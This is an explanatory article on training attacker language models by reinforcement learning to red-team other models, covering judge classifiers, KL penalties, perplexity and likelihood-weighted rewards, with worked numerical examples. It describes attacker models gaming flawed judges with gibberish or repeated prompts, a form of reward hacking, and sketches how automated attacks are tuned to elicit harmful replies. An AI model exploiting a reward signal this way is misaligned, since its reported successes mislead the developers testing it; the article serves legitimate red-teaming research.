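# Keeping Prompts Fluent, Realistic and On Topic in Reinforcement-Learning Red-Teaming

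## How an attacker model is trained, and why its prompts turn into nonsense

Red-teaming a language model means searching, usually before release, for inputs that make it misbehave, for example by insulting someone, leaking private data or giving dangerous help. People first did this by hand, which is slow and costly. Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) automated part of the work in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They had one language model write questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot and used a classifier to pick out offensive replies. In the most aggressive version, they trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that outputs with high scores become more likely.

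Later work has kept this design, but a model rewarded only for making another model fail often stops writing usable language. Its prompts turn into random characters, strings of unrelated words, or one phrase repeated with small changes. Sometimes they stay readable but drift away from the subject they were supposed to test. Developers have added penalties, filters and rules to training to prevent this, and their effects are easier to understand after seeing how training works without them.

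### One turn of the training loop

The attacker is the language model that writes prompts. The target is the model under test, and the judge is the classifier or model that scores the target's response. One training step runs as follows:

1. The attacker receives a short piece of starting text, for instance the first line of a numbered list of questions, and continues it into a prompt.
2. The target answers the prompt.
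3. The judge reads the answer, in many set-ups together with the prompt, and returns a number. This number is the reward.
4. The training algorithm changes the attacker's weights. In a typical algorithm, prompts that scored above the average of their batch become more probable and prompts that scored below it become less so.

The cycle then starts again with fresh prompts, for hundreds of steps or more, while the target and the judge stay as they are. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write the bare goal as

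maximise E[R(y)], where x ~ π and y ~ p(· | x)

Here π is the attacker, x is a prompt it writes, p is the target, y is the target's response, R is the judge's score, and E is the average over many prompts and responses. Training the attacker requires access to the target's responses but not to its weights.

Each step is quick with small models. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) timed a set-up with a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker, a target of the same size and an 8-billion-parameter judge. One step took about 4.4 seconds, with 2.1 spent on writing the attacker's prompts, 0.2 on generating the target's answers, 1.3 on judging and 0.9 on updating the weights.

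The judge can be almost anything that returns a number, and that number is the attacker's only information about whether an attack succeeded. Perez and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter model to recognise offensive replies, and they note that a few lines of code that look for a social security number would also work. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the reward for unsafe content is the average of two scores: the probability that a language model answers "yes" when asked whether the attack worked, and the output of OpenAI's moderation classifier. The attacker in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) gets its reward from the detectors in garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses.

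### Log-probability and perplexity

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. The log-probability of a token in a text is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it at that position, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A token with a probability of 5% has a log-probability of about −3 nats, and one with a probability of 100% has a log-probability of 0.

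Log-probabilities add up along a text. For a text x of T tokens,

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Each further token adds a negative number, or zero if the model was certain of it, so a text never gains probability as it grows, and long texts usually come out less probable than short ones. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging first and then undoing the logarithm:

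perplexity = exp(−log p(x) / T)

If ten tokens each have a log-probability of −3 nats, the sum is −30, the average is −3, and the perplexity is e³, or about 20. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step, so lower perplexity means more predictable text.

Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so a sentence of medical jargon can have high perplexity under one model and low perplexity under another. Because perplexity is based on an average, it can also hide a single very unlikely token. Nine tokens with log-probabilities of −1 and one with −21 also sum to −30 and give a perplexity of 20, even though the −21 token has a probability below one in a billion.

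### Why success alone does not keep language intact

Attackers usually start from a pretrained model, so their first prompts are fluent. Nothing in E[R(y)] keeps them that way, because it contains the judge's score and no term for grammar, meaning or subject. An update that raises the score therefore counts as an improvement even if it ruins the grammar. Judges add to the problem because they are trained on ordinary text, and their scores for anything else are unreliable. If they scored every possible text correctly, the damage might be limited, because the attacker would still have to produce prompts that made the target fail.

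Kwon and colleagues write that toxicity classifiers may give gibberish more or less random scores, for example 0.2 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that an attacker's training can settle at those scores. The range is their example rather than a measurement, but it fits their finding that attackers trained on the unconstrained score found no successful attacks.

Training can reinforce a prompt that scores only 0.25, because it compares each prompt with the rest of its batch. Suppose an attacker writes eight prompts against a well-defended target. Seven are coherent, but the target refuses them and the judge scores each refusal at 0.01. The eighth is a jumble, and the judge gives it 0.25. The jumble is far above the batch average of 0.04, so the update makes jumbles more probable. After several hundred steps, nearly every prompt is a jumble that scores about 0.25. A coherent attack that would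 score 0.9 may still exist, but the attacker now writes coherent sentences so rarely that it has almost no chance of finding it. Real successes are also scarce early in training, which makes this worse. When Perez and colleagues sampled half a million questions from an untrained attacker, only 3.7% drew an offensive reply, and that was against a chatbot with far weaker defences than a current one.

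Kwon and colleagues train a GFlowNet, a model that samples prompts in proportion to their reward instead of maximizing reward. The sheer number of nonsense prompts adds to the problem for such a model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. If one string in a billion were a working attack with a reward of 0.9 and all the others had a reward of 0.25, a perfectly trained sampler would still produce nonsense almost every time.

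A nonsensical *prompt* can affect the score for the *response* in two ways. Many judges, including those of Perez and of Kwon, read the prompt along with the response, so the nonsense is part of their input. The target's answers to strange input are also often strange themselves, which can mislead a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines this second effect, among other sources of judge error. It compares four widely used safety judges with human labels on 6,642 responses that several kinds of attack had drawn from four models. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges did on average only slightly better than chance. Much of the apparent success of some attacks came from responses that a judge wrongly called harmful.

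The sample was hard because another automatic judge had marked every response in it as harmful before any human saw it. The harmless responses were therefore all cases that a similar system had misjudged. The same judges would do much better on a plain mixture of refusals and compliant answers. But the selected sample is the relevant one here, because an attacker is rewarded for responses that a judge marks as harmful.

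Judges also miss harmful responses. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of the responses could add up to 0.24 to the share of harmful responses that a judge missed. An attacker may therefore get no reward for a prompt that draws out a harmful response in an unfamiliar style.

One result that Hong and colleagues present as a success looks like a plain case of judge error. Their attacker found 196 prompts that drew "toxic" responses from a chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained to avoid such output. In the four examples chosen for the main text, the prompts are harmless, slightly odd questions about things like cooking or college football, and the responses are polite, muddled explanations of why the question makes no sense. The classifier gave these responses a 51% to 94% probability of being toxic. Sixteen people who tried to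 provoke the same model by hand never got a response above 50%. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign of the strength of automatic red-teaming. It could be explained at least as well by the people looking for toxic replies while the attacker had found replies that the classifier wrongly scores as toxic.

The prompts in that example were readable, so judge error doesn't always lead to gibberish. Optimisation favours whatever the judge wrongly scores highly, and it finds these errors more often than chance does. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report that random gibberish scored badly with models trained to rate answers, while gibberish found by reinforcement learning outscored good reference answers.

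Broken text can be an effective attack, so the judge is not always at fault when an attacker produces it. Hong and colleagues noticed that their attacker sometimes sent unfinished sentences to Dolly, an instruction-following model, because Dolly tended to continue them instead of treating them as requests. Rewards for variety can also push an attacker towards nonsense. To stop their attacker from repeating itself, they rewarded it for prompts unlike its earlier ones and for randomness in its choice of tokens, but random strings are also very unlike earlier prompts. In their instruction-following experiments, they added a separate penalty for gibberish.

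Repetition is a different failure with a related cause. Once a few prompts score well, the attacker can raise its average score most quickly by writing them again. According to *Active Attacks* (2025), maximising toxicity alone drives the attacker to exploit a few high-reward modes. This is usually called mode collapse, and it can happen even when the prompts are in perfect English. In the most heavily optimised run by Perez and colleagues, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible".

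### Fluent, probable, realistic, relevant

Papers on this subject often use "natural" to describe prompts, which could mean any of four things. A fluent prompt is well formed and readable. A probable prompt is one to which a particular model assigns high probability, as measured by low perplexity. A realistic prompt could plausibly appear in the target's actual use. A relevant prompt stays on the assigned topic, goal or conversation.

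Suppose the target is a railway company's help assistant and the topic under test is refunds for late trains. The invented prompts below differ in which of the four properties they have. The probability entries are what one would expect from an ordinary language model, not measured values.

| Prompt | Fluent | Probable | Realistic | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven polite accordions audited the harbour before Lent. | yes | no | no | no |
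| the the the the the the the the the the | no | yes, after the first few | no | no |
| refnd?? trian 2hrs late wat do i do | no | no | yes | yes |
| What can I claim if my train is four hundred years late? | yes | fairly | no | yes |
| What time does the station café open? | yes | yes | yes | no |

The misspelt complaint is difficult for developers because real passengers write like that, yet it has high perplexity, and a detector trained to catch bad grammar may well count it as gibberish. Hong and colleagues used such a detector because they wanted instructions that looked natural and human. Its categories run from keyboard noise through "word salad" (real words in no sensible order) to "mild gibberish", which covers text with grammatical errors. Penalising mild gibberish makes prompts more fluent but may make them less realistic. The row of repeated words has the opposite problem. The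 text is useless, but its perplexity falls as the repetition continues because a language model soon gives the next "the" a high probability.

Perez and colleagues gave the original reason for wanting natural prompts, which is that test cases should be well-formed "in order to be representative of failures that users may encounter". They contrasted this with gradient-based search, which uses the target model's gradients to decide which tokens to swap and often produces strings that nobody can read. Such strings show that a model can fail but give little idea of where or why, so they also wanted readable questions that developers could group and study. They clustered their own failing questions and used the offensive replies to identify changes such as removing certain examples from the training data or blocking certain phrases.

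The first reason is an argument for realism, but a pretrained attacker supplies fluency, and the argument assumes that fluent prompts will also be realistic. That assumption was fairly safe for Perez and colleagues, who were testing a general chatbot with the kind of questions that open a conversation. It is weaker for a target with a narrow job, because most fluent sentences are ones that no user would send it.

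Developers can intervene at five points in the process:

- in the starting weights, by beginning from a pretrained model that already writes well;
- in the training loss, with a term that charges the attacker for moving away from a reference model, a frozen language model that is usually its own starting point;
- in the reward, by combining the judge's score with a score for the prompt itself;
- in rules on the output, such as the requirement by Perez and colleagues that every test case contain a question mark, or the reward of −0.2 that *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* gives to output from which no attack can be extracted (a failed attack earns 0, a successful one 1);
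- in filtering after generation, by discarding bad prompts before anyone counts them as results.

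## The KL penalty: tying the attacker to a reference model

The usual addition to the training loss is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here one distribution is the attacker's and the other is the reference model's, and each covers every prompt that the model could write. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, set out the general objective for training a language model in this way. With π₀ for the reference model, it reads

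maximise E[R(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where x ~ π

Here R(x) is the judge's score for prompt x, averaged over the responses the target might give, and

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(x) − log π₀(x)], where x ~ π

The divergence is zero if the two models give every prompt the same probability, and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how much reward the attacker must gain to offset each nat of divergence.

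### Estimating the penalty from sampled tokens

Nobody can sum over every possible prompt. But the divergence is an average over the attacker's own prompts, and every training step produces a batch of those anyway. The training code runs the reference model over each prompt and compares the two models' log-probabilities token by token:

log π(x) − log π₀(x) = Σₜ [log π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − log π₀(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)]

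The batch average of this log-ratio estimates the KL. Suppose the attacker gives a ten-token prompt a log-probability of −12 nats and the reference model gives it −30, so the log-ratio is 18 nats. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 1.8, which is more than the highest possible reward from a judge that scores between 0 and 1. With β at 0.001, the penalty is 0.018, which hardly matters.

Most implementations can treat the penalty as part of the reward. Korbak and colleagues note that the objective equals an ordinary expected reward if one replaces R with

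R′(x) = R(x) − β[log π(x) − log π₀(x)]

Unlike the judge's score, R′ falls as the attacker becomes more likely to write a prompt. Each time training doubles the prompt's probability, the log-ratio rises by 0.69 nats and R′ falls by 0.69β, even if the target still fails as badly as before.

Perez and colleagues used a variant that compares the two models' full next-token distributions at each position, whereas the sampled log-ratio uses only the probabilities of the token the attacker chose. The full comparison gives a less noisy estimate but requires handling a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

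### Two pressures in one term

The divergence splits into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = −H(π) + H(π, π₀)

The attacker's entropy, H(π) = −E[log π(x)], measures how widely the attacker spreads probability over different prompts. The cross-entropy, H(π, π₀) = −E[log π₀(x)], is the average negative log-probability that the reference model gives to the attacker's prompts. The KL penalty rewards the attacker for high entropy and penalises it for high cross-entropy.

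The cross-entropy term pushes the attacker towards text to which the reference model assigns high probability. It is closely related to perplexity but is not corrected for length. Alone, it would push the attacker towards the single prompt with the highest reference probability, which would probably be short and dull. The entropy term counteracts this by rewarding variety.

Suppose there are only three possible prompts, and the reference model writes an ordinary question 90% of the time, a fluent attack 9.99% of the time and gibberish 0.01% of the time. An attacker that copies these proportions has an entropy and a cross-entropy of 0.33 nats each, so its KL is zero. An attacker that always writes the ordinary question lowers its cross-entropy to 0.11 nats, but its entropy drops to zero, so its KL is 0.11 nats. Always writing the fluent attack gives a KL of 2.3 nats, and always writing the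 gibberish gives 9.2.

Red-teaming papers give different reasons for using the penalty, and each reason corresponds to one part of it. Perez and colleagues added it to stop training from "collapsing to a single, high-reward generation", which the entropy term discourages. They relied on starting from a large pretrained model to keep prompts well-formed. Hong and colleagues describe the penalty as a way to keep the attacker close to natural language and avoid gibberish, which is the effect of the cross-entropy term.

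### The best attacker under the penalty

The objective has an exact solution. Write it out as a sum over prompts:

J(π) = Σₓ π(x) [R(x) + β log π₀(x) − β log π(x)]

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(R(x)/β) and rescaling so that the results add up to 1:

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(R(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σₓ π₀(x) exp(R(x)/β)

Taking logarithms gives R(x) + β log π₀(x) = β log π*(x) + β log Z. Putting this into the sum leaves

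J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the attacker, and a KL is never negative, so J is highest when the attacker equals π*. The ideal attacker is the reference model with each prompt's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

Suppose the judge scores the ordinary question 0.05 and the fluent attack 0.6, but mistakenly gives the gibberish the maximum of 1.0. The optimum then depends on β as follows.

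| Prompt | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum, β = 0.3 | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Optimum, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 0.9 | 0.05 | 58.9% | 3.4% | under 0.01% |
| Fluent attack | 0.0999 | 0.6 | 40.9% | 91.6% | 25.1% |
| Gibberish | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.2% | 5.0% | 74.9% |
| Average reward | | | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

At 0.3 the attacker still spends most of its prompts on ordinary questions. At 0.1 it writes the fluent attack nine times out of ten. Halving β once more hands three quarters of its output to gibberish. The change is abrupt because β sits inside an exponential. The ratio between two prompts at the optimum obeys

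log [π*(a)/π*(b)] = log [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β

so a lead of 0.4 in reward offsets 4 nats of reference log-probability at β = 0.1 and 8 nats at β = 0.05. The gibberish is 6.9 nats less probable than the attack, and it overtakes the attack once β drops below about 0.058. A developer who watched only the average reward would see it rise steadily from 0.28 to 0.90 and would choose the worst of the three settings.

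The penalty does remove one difficulty, because the number of nonsense strings no longer matters. In π*, their combined weight is the total probability the reference model gives them, multiplied by whatever factor the judge's errors contribute.

Real training also stops before the attacker reaches π*. An attacker that starts at the reference model generates the gibberish in the example about once in 10,000 prompts, and each of Hong and colleagues' instruction-following runs generated 40,000 prompts. A short run might produce the gibberish a few times, or never. The starting weights, the learning rate and the length of training therefore help β keep prompts readable, so it is hard to tell from a readable result how much the penalty contributed.

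### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues point out that π* has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(R(x)/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Training then amounts to variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior with a simpler model.

The reading is most literal if the reward is the logarithm of a probability. If we treat the three rewards in the example as each prompt's chance of success, use their logarithms as rewards and set β to 1, then exp(R(x)/β) is the chance of success, and π* is the distribution of the reference model's prompts given that they succeed. Of the reference model's prompts, 10.5% would succeed, and of those 43% would be ordinary questions, 57% fluent attacks and 0.1% gibberish. A smaller β in effect counts the judge's verdict many times, including its errors. Lowering β to 0.1 raises each chance of success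 to the tenth power, as if the prompt had to succeed ten times in a row, and the share of gibberish, which always succeeds, rises to 14%.

If a single prompt has the highest reward, an attacker that maximises expected reward writes only that prompt, because any other would lower the average. Korbak and colleagues stress that this holds even with a perfect reward function and perfect exploration. They cite earlier work on translation, summarisation, story writing and code generation in which training on reward reduced both fluency and variety. They add that methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work about as well, and conclude that the combination of reward and a KL penalty succeeds because of the KL term, not because it maximises reward.

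That conclusion goes further than their evidence. The theory proves that the unpenalised optimum collapses, but not that a run of a few hundred steps reaches it, and some attackers have trained without the penalty. By the paper's own account, the Bayesian view also gives little guidance on choosing hyperparameters, including β.

More usefully, it separates training that aims at the wrong distribution from training that fails to reach the right one. In the three-prompt example at β = 0.05, the target distribution is mostly gibberish, so a longer or more careful run would only make the attacker worse. Repetition can come from failing to reach the right distribution. Suppose 100 equally probable attacks all earn the same reward, so π* gives each 1%. An attacker that writes only one of them has a KL of log 100, or 4.6 nats, from π*. At β = 0.1 it loses 0.46 by ignoring the other 99, which is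 a strong reason to spread out. At β = 0.001 it loses less than 0.005, which noise in the judge's scores could easily hide.

### Perez and colleagues: fluent questions about being invisible

Perez and colleagues used a fine-tuned version of the pretrained model as the reference for their KL penalty. They first had the pretrained model write questions from a one-line instruction, which they called the zero-shot sample. Of these questions, 18,444 drew offensive replies, and they fine-tuned the model on 90% of those for one epoch. Reinforcement learning also started from this fine-tuned model.

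Their loss was α times the KL penalty plus (1 − α) times the reinforcement-learning loss, with α at 0.4, 0.35 or 0.3. The figure comparable to β is α / (1 − α), which ranged from 0.67 down to 0.43. The reward also had an unusual scale, since it was minus the logarithm of the probability that the reply was inoffensive. A reply earned 4.6 if the classifier considered it 99% likely to be offensive, and 9.2 at 99.99%. Because the reward had no upper limit, it could outweigh any penalty if the classifier was confident enough that the reply was offensive.

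| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

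Self-BLEU measures how much each question's wording overlaps with the others', so a high value means repetitive questions. At α = 0.4, the attacker did slightly better than the paid adversaries, and its questions were nearly as varied by this measure. Lowering α to 0.35 doubled the share of offensive replies and nearly halved the share of distinct three-word sequences. At 0.3, the attacker succeeded over 40% of the time. In that run, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most of those asked in some form what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

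So at 0.3 the penalty failed to do what Perez and colleagues used it for, but the prompts stayed fluent. The decomposition helps explain how both could happen. A language model is fairly likely to include a stock question about being invisible in a list of questions to ask someone, so repeating that question keeps the cross-entropy low. Repetition also lowers the attacker's entropy, but entropy can't fall below zero. An attacker that always writes the same prompt x therefore has a KL divergence of −log π₀(x), which is 9.2 nats for a question the reference model writes once in 10,000 tries. Gibberish has a much lower probability under the reference model, so writing it leads to a far larger divergence.

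It is less clear whether the penalty kept the questions fluent, because none of the three settings had α at zero. To save memory, the team froze the first 64 of the 80 layers in the 280-billion-parameter attacker, which also limited how far its language could drift.

### Varying β and removing the penalty

Hong and colleagues tested whether a better choice of β could solve the problem of repetition. The attacker and the target were both versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with 137 million parameters each. The attacker received the first four words of a film review and added a few more, the target continued the text, and a hate-speech classifier scored the continuation. They tried values of β above and below their default of 0.001. Raising β made the successful prompts more varied but reduced the share of toxic continuations. No value matched their own method, which adds rewards for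 novelty, on both variety and toxicity. They attribute the drop in toxic continuations to the reference model, which the attacker imitates closely when β is high and which may be bad at red-teaming.

The sweep measured toxicity and variety, not readability, so it provides little evidence on whether the penalty serves the purpose Hong and colleagues give for it. The formula for the optimum suggests that the penalty can't have done much for readability at the default setting. With β at 0.001, a reward advantage of just 0.01 offsets 10 nats of reference log-probability, a factor of about 22,000 in probability. If the code applies the objective as written, the optimum is very close to pure reward maximisation, and most of what kept the language readable must have come from elsewhere. Limiting which weights were trained may have helped. Training changed only two of GPT-2's layers in these experiments,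 and only LoRA adapters (small added matrices that leave the original weights unchanged) in the instruction-following ones.

Their full method weakens the pull towards the reference model further. It adds an entropy bonus with a weight λ of 0.01, ten times β. The bonus strengthens the entropy part of the KL and leaves the cross-entropy part unchanged, so the optimum becomes

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x)^(β/(β+λ)) · exp(R(x)/(β+λ))

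with the novelty rewards counted as part of R. At these values the exponent on the reference probability is 1/11. A prompt that the reference model considers 100 billion times less probable than another falls behind by a factor of only 10, before either earns any reward. The KL term could therefore not have done the job of the separate gibberish penalty in their instruction-following experiments.

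A later comparison, *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), appears to support the penalty, since one of its key findings is that LoRA and the KL penalty are both "necessary". *RedRFT* rebuilt five methods for training attackers on one shared codebase, so that differences in implementation would not distort the results. The methods include plain reinforcement learning, the curiosity-driven method of Hong and colleagues, and two that put a hard limit on gibberish. Each used GPT-2 as the attacker, a GPT-2-sized target, prompts of at most ten tokens and a KL coefficient of 0.001.

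The results described under that heading don't support the claim for the KL penalty. Zheng and colleagues ran the curiosity-driven method with both LoRA and the penalty, with LoRA alone, and with neither. The first two runs scored about the same on a combined measure of toxicity and diversity, and the third scored clearly lower. This suggests that LoRA made the difference and that the penalty, at this strength, added little. They state more generally in their appendix that both components improve results across methods, so the penalty may have a small benefit.

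Two features of the set-up would hide a larger effect of the KL penalty. All five methods also trained with a term against gibberish, either as a penalty in the reward or as a constraint, so the KL penalty had little gibberish left to prevent. The KL coefficient was also only 0.001, which makes for a weak test. Zheng and colleagues normalise returns during training, so their coefficient is not on exactly the same scale as the β of Hong and colleagues, but the penalty is unlikely to have been strong. They say they lacked the computing resources for larger targets. It remains unknown whether a 1-billion- or 100-billion-parameter attacker needs the penalty more or less than GPT-2 does.

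### What gets past the penalty

The KL term sums the divergence over all the tokens in a prompt and then averages over prompts, so a few very strange tokens can survive if the reward for them is high enough. Suppose the attacker and the reference model agree on 27 tokens of a 30-token prompt. The attacker writes the other three, which are junk, with near certainty, while the reference model gives each a probability of one in a million. Each junk token adds 13.8 nats to the KL, for a total of 41. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 4.1, which is more than any attack can gain on a 0-to-1 reward scale. At β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.41, so the junk survives if it raises the judge's score from 0.3 to 0.8. At β = 0.001 the penalty is 0.04.

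Some implementations divide the penalty by the number of tokens, which makes it easier to hide junk among ordinary tokens. The same prompt then averages 1.4 nats per token, so its penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.14. Adding 70 ordinary tokens around the junk lowers the average to 0.41 nats and the penalty to 0.04, although the prompt is no more readable.

Repeating text inside a prompt also adds little to the KL penalty, because the reference model soon assigns high probability to each further repeat. The first few tokens of the loop add to the penalty, but the rest add almost nothing, however long the loop runs.

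The penalty can also block prompts that developers would want. It depends only on probability, so it penalises a misspelt complaint that a real passenger might send to a railway's help assistant as heavily as equally improbable gibberish. Suppose the misspelt complaint is 30 nats less probable under the reference model than the same complaint in clean spelling. With rewards between 0 and 1, a higher reward can raise one prompt's log-probability relative to another's by at most 1/β nats, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1. The optimal attacker would therefore almost never produce the misspelt version, even if it always made the target fail and the clean version never did. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of only 0.03 would offset the 30 nats, but the same advantage would also be enough for equally improbable gibberish.

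Less obvious gaps come from the reference model's training data. Perez and colleagues warn that a biased attacker model gives more probability to some demographic groups and topics than to others, and so tests them more heavily. To compensate, they generated hundreds of thousands of questions and advised developers to examine small groups of failures as well as large ones. Sampling more eventually finds rare prompts, but the KL penalty keeps them rare. If the reference model writes about one group a thousand times less often than another, and attacks on both earn the same reward, the optimal attacker keeps the same thousand-to-one ratio. A developer who wants even coverage has to impose it another way, for instance by asking for each topic in the attacker's starting text.

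### A base model or a fine-tuned attacker as reference

Choosing between the two kinds of reference model means trading coverage of ordinary text against skill at writing attacks. A base model, which has had only general pretraining, is the better standard of ordinary text because it spreads its probability over a huge range of subjects and styles and has not been trained on a judge's mistakes. But it writes few attacks, so a strong penalty makes it harder for the attacker to learn to write them. Hong and colleagues ran into this problem at high β.

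An attacker that has already had some fine-tuning makes a more skilful reference model. In the experiments of Perez and colleagues, supervised training alone raised the share of offensive replies from 3.7% to 8.7%, and the KL penalty did not count that change during reinforcement learning. Supervised training also reduced variety, with the share of distinct three-word sequences falling from 70.5% to 61.6%, and the loss did nothing afterwards to pull the attacker back towards the broader base model.

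Fine-tuning the reference model on successful prompts can also build the judge's errors into it. In the three-prompt example, full training on the prompts that succeed would turn the reference model into the posterior computed earlier, with 57% fluent attacks and 0.1% gibberish, which is almost ten times as much gibberish as in the base model. Reinforcement learning at β = 0.1 from this new reference would give an optimum with 8% gibberish, compared with 5% from the base model. A developer could avoid this by removing unreadable prompts before fine-tuning, while there are few enough to check.

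*ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) goes further by training the reference model itself for diversity. Its first stage fine-tunes a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write prompts that differ from one another in wording and meaning, with no reward for making a target fail. A frozen copy of that model then serves as the reference for a second stage, which trains the attacker to elicit toxic responses. The first stage has no KL penalty, so if rewarding diversity leads the model to write strange text, the second stage's KL penalty will not discourage it.

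Lee and Lee also reverse the divergence. They penalise KL(π₀ ‖ π), which averages over the reference model's prompts, whereas the usual penalty averages over the attacker's. The reversed form penalises the attacker heavily for dropping prompts that the reference model writes, which protects variety, but only lightly for adding new ones, so the usual direction is clearly better for keeping nonsense out. Suppose an attacker copies the reference model 90% of the time and otherwise writes gibberish that the reference model produces once in 10,000 prompts. The usual penalty is 0.60 nats and the reversed one 0.10. If the gibberish were a million times rarer under the reference model, the usual penalty would rise to about 2 nats, while the reversed one would stay at about 0.10.

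In the second stage, the weight on the penalty falls steadily to a small minimum, which keeps the attacker near the reference early in training and gives it more freedom later. Lee and Lee report that a constant weight lowered both diversity and toxicity. Their complete system beat four earlier methods on both measures, but none of their five ablations removes only the KL term, and the system differs from the earlier methods in many other ways, including a paraphrasing step and a different reward. Their main measures are toxicity and two scores for how much the prompts' wording overlaps or repeats. A list of random words would do very well on both wording scores, so the results do not show whether a reference trained for novelty still keeps prompts readable.

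## Putting likelihood and perplexity into the reward

A KL penalty uses the reference model's probabilities only in comparison with the attacker's own. A developer can also include each prompt's likelihood under a language model directly in the reward. The developer then has to decide how much weight to give likelihood relative to attack success, and whether a very likely prompt should earn more than a fairly likely one. The developer also has to choose which model supplies the token probabilities and how to combine them into a single score.

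### Judge score times reference likelihood

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, train their attacker as a GFlowNet, so it learns to sample prompts in proportion to a reward. The reward multiplies the judge's score for a prompt, s(x), by the reference model's probability of that prompt, with a separate exponent on each:

W(x) = s(x)^(1/β) · π₀(x)^(1/γ)

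The term s(x) is the geometric mean of the judge's toxicity probabilities for several responses sampled from the target, computed by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and exponentiating the result. One harmless response can pull this mean down sharply. If the judge gives four responses 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, their ordinary mean is 0.68 but their geometric mean is 0.16. The reward therefore favours prompts that make the target produce toxic responses nearly every time.

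The training loss, called trajectory balance, is

loss(x) = [log Z + log π(x) − log W(x)]²

Z is a number that training adjusts along with the attacker's weights. The loss is zero for every prompt only if π(x) = W(x)/Z, meaning that the attacker samples prompts in proportion to their reward. If log Z is −2 and a prompt's log W is −8, the attacker should give the prompt a log-probability of −6. If it currently gives the prompt −4, the update makes the prompt rarer, however well it works as an attack. The loss applies to any prompt, whatever produced it, which lets Lee and colleagues train on stored prompts from earlier steps and on prompts sampled at unusually high or low randomness.

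When γ is 1, W gives the same distribution as the KL optimum for a reward of log s(x), with β as the KL coefficient. The second exponent adds a separate control over likelihood. The table below applies both exponents to the three-prompt example from the KL section, where the judge mistakenly gives the gibberish the top score.

| β | γ | Ordinary question | Fluent attack | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
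| 1 | 1 | 43% | 57% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 | under 0.01% | 86% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 1 | under 0.01% | 3.5% | 96.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | under 0.01% | 97.3% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 makes nearly all the output gibberish, and lowering γ to 0.5 reverses this. In the last row, likelihood is weighted so heavily that the attacker writes almost only ordinary questions.

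Taking logarithms separates two effects:

log W(x) = log s(x)/β + log π₀(x)/γ

Raising a prompt's reference log-probability by one nat changes W as much as raising its log judge score by β/γ nats, so the ratio of the two settings determines how likelihood trades off against success. Their overall size determines how strongly the attacker concentrates on the best prompts. Halving both settings squares W, which keeps the ranking of prompts the same but increases the ratio between any two unequal values. Suppressing gibberish this way also reduces the variety of prompts.

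Lee and colleagues illustrate the balance with three grammatical requests that all earn nearly the highest possible judge score. Two are long-winded requests about card fraud and drugs, with reference terms in log W of −83 and −88 nats respectively. The third is a short request for a plan to disrupt a business, with a reference term of −26 nats. A perfectly trained attacker would write the business request about 10²⁵ times as often as the card fraud request.

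Much of that gap comes from length. The card-fraud request has 17 words and averages −4.9 nats per word, while the short one has 10 words and averages −2.6. At the longer request's average, its seven extra words account for about 34 nats of the 57-nat gap. The remaining 23 come from its less predictable wording.

Lee and colleagues found this balance hard to get right. They trained attackers with β at 1.0 and at values from 0.01 to 0.1. With GFlowNet training alone, the attacks either succeeded often but varied little, or varied widely but rarely succeeded.

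### Smoothing the result

To make the outcome less sensitive to the exponents, Lee and colleagues add a second stage. They collect every prompt that the attacker sampled during GFlowNet training and discard those that fall below a threshold on the judge's score or on reference log-probability. They then fine-tune the original pretrained model to imitate the remaining prompts, weighting them all equally.

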